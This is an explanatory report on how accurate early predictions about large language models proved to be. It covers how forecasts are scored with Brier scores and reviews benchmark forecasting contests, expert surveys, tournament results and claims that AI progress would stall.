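# How accurate were early public predictions about the impact of large language models

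## What was predicted after ChatGPT, and how a prediction can be scored

A large language model is a computer program that can answer questions and write prose and code. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Language models are the main kind of generative AI, which means programs that produce text, images, sound or video. These models first came into wide public use in 2022 and 2023, and technologists, journalists, economists and AI researchers made many public predictions about how they would affect work, search, schools, elections and the economy. By December 2026, enough deadlines have passed to check many of those predictions, though checking them fairly takes some care.

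### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the rush to predict

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) described how it had adapted a language model from the GPT-3.5 series for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI built a second program to score answers the way the trainers had ranked them. OpenAI then used those scores to adjust the chatbot. This last stage had no source of truth to check answers against, and OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

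OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained it in the same general way as before, first to predict the next piece of text and then to adjust to human feedback, but withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. Outsiders had to reason from test results and their own trials. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. On the day of the release, Guzman (2023) noted in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* that some key limitations remained.

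Predictions multiplied in these months partly because anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT and form an opinion. It had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, according to *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Many people were also surprised by the progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence quoted adjectives from the press ("breathtaking", "dazzling", "astounding") and concluded that most AI researchers and experienced forecasters had not expected it either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also released only fifteen weeks apart, which made the improvement in bar exam scores look very fast. That apparent pace was misleading, because OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022, long before the public saw ChatGPT.

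### Capability and impact

A capability forecast is about what a model will be able to do, such as how it will score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems used to compare models). An impact forecast is about what models will change in the world, such as jobs, elections or economic output. People easily infer the second from the first. OpenAI separated the two when it described GPT-4 as showing "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests while being "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" (quoted in insideHPC's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam*, 2023). A model that passes the bar exam may not change law firms, for instance because clients want a person to be responsible for the advice, or because someone still has to check every citation.

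The same forecaster can do badly at predicting models' test scores and well at predicting their economic effects, so a single score for accuracy about AI would hide the difference. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from 2025, which are later than the early predictions this report covers. He and most of the other forecasters had expected much lower scores on hard mathematics and programming tests than the models reached. Most of them had also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and that has held so far.

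### Four forms of statement

Some predictions included a time frame. In December 2022 Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) they judged it "quite possible" that a language model would pass within 0 to 18 months. GPT-4 passed about three months later, as Illinois Tech announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). The Volokh Conspiracy (2023), a law blog, noted that the low end of the estimate was accurate. But the words "quite possible" made the prediction hard to prove wrong, because Bommarito and Katz could still have said that a pass had been possible if every model had failed for 18 months.

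A forecaster who states a probability can't escape that way, because readers can use the number to measure how large a miss was. *2023 in AI predictions* lists a prediction by John Pressman, who gave an 80% chance that within 6 to 12 months most parties would regard the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) as solved or on its way to being solved. That did not happen, though Pressman had allowed a 20% chance that he would be wrong.

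Vague and undated claims are far more common, and forecasters often combine them with precise ones. The investor Rob Toews predicted, in a column that Radical Ventures (2022) summarised, that GPT-4 would come out "in the next couple months" and would be "a big deal". Only the timing can be checked, and it was roughly right, though perhaps a few weeks off. The main claim of the post *gpt-4 prediction* is that GPT-4 "won't be very useful", and its author refused to attach numbers because nobody knew enough to make them more than trivially informed. A precise figure can suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has, but a probability near 50% is an honest way to express ignorance, whereas "not very useful" fits almost any outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9.

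The fourth form is the warning, a prediction that the speaker hopes will not come true. Many statements about AI and the 2024 elections were warnings. A warning can have a date and a probability like any other prediction, but the speaker wants people to act on it, and their actions change the outcome.

### How the scoring works

A prediction can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, which define what would make it true or false, and by when. Two entries in *2023 in AI predictions* differ in how clearly they do this. Elon Musk said in late 2023 that AI was "less than 3 years" from being able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, "or discover new physics, invent new technology". The three years ran out in November 2026, but whether Musk was right depends on whether one item on the list is enough, and on who judges the novel. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning,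 gave a 50% chance that a typical language model of 2030, given five randomly chosen theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, would solve more of them than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and do so faster. People with opposing views about AI could run that test and agree on the result.

Even a prediction about a benchmark score needs a rule for which measurement counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first reported a result of 66.3% on a test of simple computer use, then changed it to 72.6% after publication. The median forecast was 60%, so the edit doubled the forecast's error.

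The Brier score is the standard measure for forecasts with a stated probability and a known outcome. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. In an invented example, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, gave probabilities in January 2023 for four events, each with a deadline at the end of 2024.

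| Event | Ada | Ben | Outcome | Ada's squared gap | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a certain medical exam | 90% | 70% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A certain newspaper replaces all its reporters | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| A certain country bans chatbots | 10% | 20% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A certain bank gives every employee a chatbot | 90% | 70% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.21 | 0.145 |

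Ada came closer than Ben on three of the four events but has the worse score, because squaring adds a large penalty for one confident miss. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is easy to beat. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Who predicted 2022* reports that 11% of entrants in the blog's forecasting contest for that year, which used a different scoring formula, did worse than they would have done by answering 50% throughout.

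The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, but if they state 100% to sound decisive, they can expect a worse score of 0.30. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.

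Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and measuring this takes a long series of forecasts. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, forecasting a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration can't be measured for most of the public predictions of 2022 and 2023, because the people who made them made only a handful each and rarely gave numbers. It matters mainly in forecasting tournaments, where many people assign probabilities to the same list of questions.

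A score means little without a baseline, such as the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. All four events in the table are changes, and a sceptic who gave each a 10% chance would have scored 0.41, worse than both Ada and Ben. In Brier's own example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, while repeating one probability every time would have scored 0.42 at best.

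The other baseline is trend extrapolation, which assumes that a measured past trend will continue. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. According to Cato Unbound, the average expert did slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said it is very hard for anyone to beat such formulas when predicting about five years ahead.

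For language models, the two baselines give very different answers, and extrapolation requires choosing a trend and a scale. Todd admits to making a mistake with each. The first was aiming halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, when the faster one continued. The second was reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial. On the curve that progress had been following, that rise was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

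### What makes a fair verdict hard

People keep quoting spectacular failures, but a 2023 prediction that offices would look much the same in 2026 is unlikely to be quoted, whether it was right or wrong. Even *2023 in AI predictions*, a conscientious collection, consists mostly of predictions that dramatic change would come soon. When a reader objected, the compiler replied that predictions of slow progress had not stood out because they seemed like the default, and added a few. The proportion of failures in such a list therefore depends heavily on what the compiler found worth writing down.

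Headlines often omit the conditions attached to a claim. OpenAI's announcement said that the bar exam was *simulated* and that the model was weak in real-world settings, but insideHPC's headline mentioned only the top 10 percent. Similarly, someone who said "could, if firms adopt it" may be quoted three years later as having said "will". A prediction must therefore be scored on its original wording.

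Tetlock and colleagues list "off on timing" among the classic defences of people whose predictions have failed, meaning that the event will still happen, only later. That is sometimes true, but the Brier score does not distinguish a late event from one that never happens. Someone who gave 90% to an event by the end of 2024 gets 0.81 in either case, even if the event happens in January 2025. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and has marked them every January since. One put the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. No such lane appeared before then, so the prediction was technically correct. But nobody was building one afterwards either, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) marks the prediction as too optimistic.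 Few forecasters are as strict with themselves. Todd suggests a rough correction for the heads of AI companies, on the record since early 2025, because what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. There is no agreed rule for how much credit such predictions deserve.

Warnings are hard to score because people who heed one may prevent the event, which makes the warning look foolish. This is usually called a self-defeating prophecy. The standard example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong. Sceptics concluded that the danger had been overblown, and pointed to countries such as South Korea and Russia that had done little and came through. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues instead that programmers had sent repaired software around the world,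 which protected even those who had not prepared, and that tests beforehand had shown the faults were real. A quiet outcome fits both accounts, but evidence about the steps between the warning and the outcome can distinguish them, above all whether anyone took precautions and what happened in places the precautions did not reach.

Many predictions have deadlines that are still ahead, some by many years. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions that Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997, which nobody could fully score until 2022. Ted Sanders's claim that "transformative" AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely could look very bad at any time, but it can't be confirmed before 2043. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true early, but it can't fail before then. So as of 2026, the predictions that have already failed are mostly from people who expected fast change and named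 a near date.

### Five verdicts

Given all this, a plain true or false is too coarse for the predictions of 2022 and 2023. Five verdicts cover them:

- **Borne out.** What the speaker described happened by the date given, under the conditions the speaker set.
- **Wrong.** The date has passed and the change has not come, or the speaker ruled something out and it happened.
- **Right in direction but wrong in timing.** The change came, or measurements show it well under way, but markedly later or earlier than predicted. The speaker's continued confidence does not count as evidence.
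- **Not yet decidable.** The deadline lies ahead, or the figures that would settle the matter do not exist yet.
- **Too vague to score.** Informed people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

Predictions stated as probabilities also need a Brier score, because a person who gave 30% to something that then happened was not simply wrong. The verdict on a warning covers only whether the harm occurred. Whether the warning helped prevent the harm is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

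## Forecasts of what the models would be able to do

Early predictions about test scores are the easiest to check because forecasters stated probabilities, the tests already existed, and in a few cases several groups answered the same question. Nearly all the forecasters expected slower progress than language models made, and people with outstanding records in other fields did worse than AI specialists.

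### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. Entrants forecast the best score any system would have achieved on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH contains problems from high school mathematics contests, without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions that range from high school subjects to professional exams. The other two benchmarks test image and video recognition. Each forecasting question had a prize pool of $5,000, and Steinhardt recruited entrants through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

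In 2021 the best systems scored 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The entrants' combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). The entrants had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely.

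Unlucky timing made the MATH miss look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been slightly too high if the contest had closed a day earlier. This is a good reason not to judge forecasts by a single date. But the timing doesn't excuse the miss, because the forecasters' stated range was supposed to allow for sudden jumps, and they also missed on MMLU.

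Hypermind's software limited how wide a range entrants could state, but this explains only a little of the error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without the limit his range might have included the MMLU result, but that it would very probably still have missed the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026, and Minerva passed that mark in 2022.

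Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the image benchmark, which measures whether a system still recognises a picture after someone has altered it to fool the system. So the entrants' underestimates elsewhere were not simply due to pessimism about AI.

Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, though this was an impression from conversations, since hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast. He had thought the MATH forecasts too ambitious himself, and when his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what any model could do. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, listing the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models, and estimating how many points each might add. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell near the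 middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he reviewed his reasoning and found that he had named most of the causes but had forgotten that developers would also train on more data.

Steinhardt then ranked everyone who had forecast the same two benchmarks. He put himself about level with Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with good records. He ranked the AI experts from a large 2022 tournament next, then the superforecasters from the same tournament, and the Hypermind entrants last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the top and bottom of this ranking and describes Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated.

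Two questions are little evidence for such a strong word. Steinhardt was also grading his own forecasts, on a benchmark that his group had built. The tournament's participants had given him no forecasts for 2023 to grade, only for 2024. The 2024 result didn't exist yet, so he compared their ranges with Metaculus's newer forecast for that year. His ranking of experts above superforecasters was therefore provisional until the tournament's own questions resolved.

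### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and about related nearer-term developments. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The full report counts 80 domain experts, 32 of them in AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Rose Hadshar reverses the two totals in a post written with the institute, but a table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI, so the full report's count must be right.

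*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Answers to questions about later dates would come too late to award prizes for accuracy, so on those questions they rewarded the participants who best predicted the others' forecasts.

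The merged groups were meant to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They disagreed most about the long-run danger from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

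By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four outcomes in which AI did much better than the participants had expected, and the probability each group had given to them. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
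|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question is the simplest to score because it has a yes-or-no outcome. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast therefore has a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

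Those two scores look similar, even though the experts gave the medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups thought it unlikely, and squaring hardly separates two forecasts that are close to zero. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened and drops the minus sign. It is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, a wider gap, because the penalty rises more and more steeply as that probability approaches zero. Someone who had to prepare for the event would probably care about that difference.

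The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, which supports Steinhardt's provisional ranking. But the four outcomes provide less evidence than four independent tests would, because better language models raised all the scores together. A forecaster who expected slow progress in general would have missed on all four. The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement take rapid AI progress seriously. The result may apply more to these experts than to AI researchers in general.

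### Why the two groups tied overall

The experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were counted. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The other subjects included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and on some of these the experts missed by more. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

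On these questions the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, as they had on AI. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on language models but less accurate on green hydrogen. An overall score averages results across such topics, so it is a poor guide to which group to trust on AI. It does show that both groups knew something, because members of the educated public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

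Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple formulas, the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Each time a rare event doesn't happen, a person who gave it a sensible 5% chance scores slightly worse than a formula that gave it no chance. The formula scores worse only if the event happens, and a three-year window may contain no such event. A no-change forecast would have done very badly on MATH, where scores rose quickly.

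The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. For example, suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the midpoint of 30% scores 0.09. If it does happen, their scores average 0.53 and the midpoint scores 0.49. Either way, the midpoint's score is 0.04 better than the average, because the errors the two people don't share partly cancel.

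Taking the median doesn't remove an error that nearly all forecasters share, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly. Even the tournament's median forecasts showed only weak signs of being more accurate than a forecast of no change, and they were no more accurate than extrapolating past trends.

The organisers had also hoped to learn from near-term accuracy whose long-term fears deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the danger by 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

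The institute ran the tournament, chose the questions and scored the forecasts. It chose questions relevant to catastrophes, which is why they covered AI tests, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. With a different mix of questions, either group could have scored better than the other.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The tournament's 32 AI experts were volunteers who spent months forecasting. The best source on what ordinary AI researchers expected is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace leads. In 2016 Grace got answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 respondents, and in the autumn of 2023, with 2,778 from six venues. A further round in December 2024 had more than 1,000 respondents.

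Each survey asked researchers when AI would reach certain milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys, with help from other judges on some of the harder calls. Each forecast year below is the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached, as graded in 2023 |
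|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
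| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

The 2016 group seems to have forecast well, with no general lean towards optimism or pessimism. Six milestones came earlier than forecast and six came later. But Planned Obsolescence notes that language and programming moved faster than these researchers had expected, while games and robots moved more slowly.

The 2022 group looks much worse. Nine milestones came early and none came late, but none could have been late when Alexander did the grading, because every forecast in that survey was for 2024 or after. It is fairer to judge the forecasts by how extreme the surprises were. Researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as they did. Well-calibrated forecasts for the 32 milestones on the list should have produced about three such surprises at most. Here too the surprises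 were connected, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the milestones. It came out about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

The 2022 survey kept the old questions so that the rounds would match, even though AI had already reached some of the milestones. AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the median answer for poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder. Alexander's explanation is that people pick a distance that sounds reasonable, so something that seems hard but possible gets "about six years" in 2016 and "about six years" again in 2022. The median shift in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years later. The dates would have moved six years later if respondents had only been answering this way, and would not have moved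 if they had been forecasting real dates and had learned nothing new.

The forecasts also depended on how the questions were worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey in which half of the respondents named the year when a milestone would become 50% likely, while the others estimated how likely it would be by certain fixed years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first wording put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, though a careful forecaster should give nearly the same answer to both questions. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before, and each answered questions on only four of the 39 tasks.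 Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

An analysis that Alexander cites suggests that experienced forecasters also find AI harder to predict than other subjects. Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus with a simple formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder, and the Metaculus forecasts on them were still much more informative than the formula.

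### The forecast for famous problems in mathematics

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, researchers' forecast of when machines would do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But their forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Forecasts were worst for mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when AI could solve long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Their combined answer was 27 years, the longest for any task on the list. The definition of feasible was generous, requiring only that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year of choosing to try. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey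 was about 2054, slightly later than before, although the models had improved during the year.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the September solution stands, the researchers were right that AI would solve such a problem, but their median forecast of about 30 years was too long by about 28. An error this large is hard to attribute to bad luck, even though a median is only the date with even odds and some respondents surely gave a fair probability to an earlier year.

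The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the institute that ran the 2022 tournament, did better with forecasts made in August and September 2025, though on an easier question. Its *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve *or substantially assist in solving* a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). If the September solution stands, the Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. This looks respectable but overstates the experts' accuracy, because the score ignores timing and the event would have come about 14 years before the deadline.

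Forecasts with shorter deadlines did worse. Todd, who is on the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would mean a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics.

### Whether the ranking lasted

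The groups ranked in much the same order in forecasts from 2025 as they had in 2022, even though everyone had by then seen ChatGPT and had three years to adjust. This suggests that the earlier differences between them were not a fluke. In his October 2026 tally of 18 months of forecasts, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies came closest but were slightly too optimistic.

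Many of the figures come from LEAP, which questions the same panel of experts every month and also polls superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd's count is informal, and he took part in the survey himself, chose which forecasts to discuss, and admits he rushed his own. But the largest misses are so large that stricter scoring would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

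The heads of AI companies predicted well partly because they were inclined to expect fast progress. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of what those leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. When progress is very fast, the people who expect the most will usually be the most accurate, whether or not they have good reasons. The leaders also knew about unreleased models, and the evidence so far doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from that knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

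By contrast, the 421 people surveyed by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025 made forecasts that were mostly close. Epoch AI analysed the results a year later. Besides FrontierMath, the benchmarks covered open-ended machine learning research (RE-Bench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), computer security contests (Cybench) and simple computer use (OSWorld).

| Benchmark | Best score at end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
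|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two median forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, and some respondents' notes help explain it. These respondents were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high computer security scores for fear of drawing attention to the dangers.

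The AI Digest survey and LEAP can be compared directly on FrontierMath. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, answering some months later and with more information, expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was still above most of the panel. The AI Digest respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Familiarity with recent results may have mattered more than enthusiasm, although one survey over one year isn't enough to tell.

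These respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear danger from its models to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

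A few forecasters in 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. It includes many figures for specific dates, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the ones for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a step predicted to take ten months was taking about fifteen. In July they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

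They reached the 65% by grouping the predictions by category and then combining the categories. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they preferred the method that gave the lower figure. The individual results varied widely. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Progress on the length of coding task that AI can complete was either 4% faster than predicted or 34% slower, depending on whether the comparison uses the model behind the scenario or the graph that was published by mistake.

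Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published them with the results in a spreadsheet so that others could check. In 2021 Lifland was among the forecasters who thought a MATH score of 50% within a year was almost impossible. Four years later he helped to write one of the forecasts that predicted the fastest AI progress. It proved too fast, though most panels had erred by more in the other direction. On revenue, however, he and his co-authors forecast only $38 billion a year, annualised, for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

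## Claims that progress would stall and that false answers would disappear

Tournament forecasters gave numerical estimates of how fast language models would improve, but some of the best-known public predictions were based on faults in the models of the time. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Bryan Caplan thought these faults showed that the technology was near its limits or badly oversold. Several technology executives thought hallucination, one of these faults, would be mostly gone by about 2025.

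### Marcus and the wall

On 10 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, *Nautilus* magazine published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Deep learning, the method behind large language models, trains large neural networks on data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more text. Many people took these "scaling laws" to mean that making models larger would keep making them more intelligent. Marcus objected that the laws measured how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension. He also thought they were only observed patterns that might end, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

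Marcus cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models improved little on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, as he had argued throughout his career.

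The essay is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was "perhaps" near diminishing returns. He gave no date or target score and didn't say that models would stop improving, so the prediction is too vague to judge.

His remarks about reasoning are easier to check. He complained that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic, and sixteen weeks later Google's Minerva made its large gain on the MATH benchmark. Google achieved this by training a language model on additional text, which is close to the approach he doubted. His complaint about truthfulness proved more accurate.

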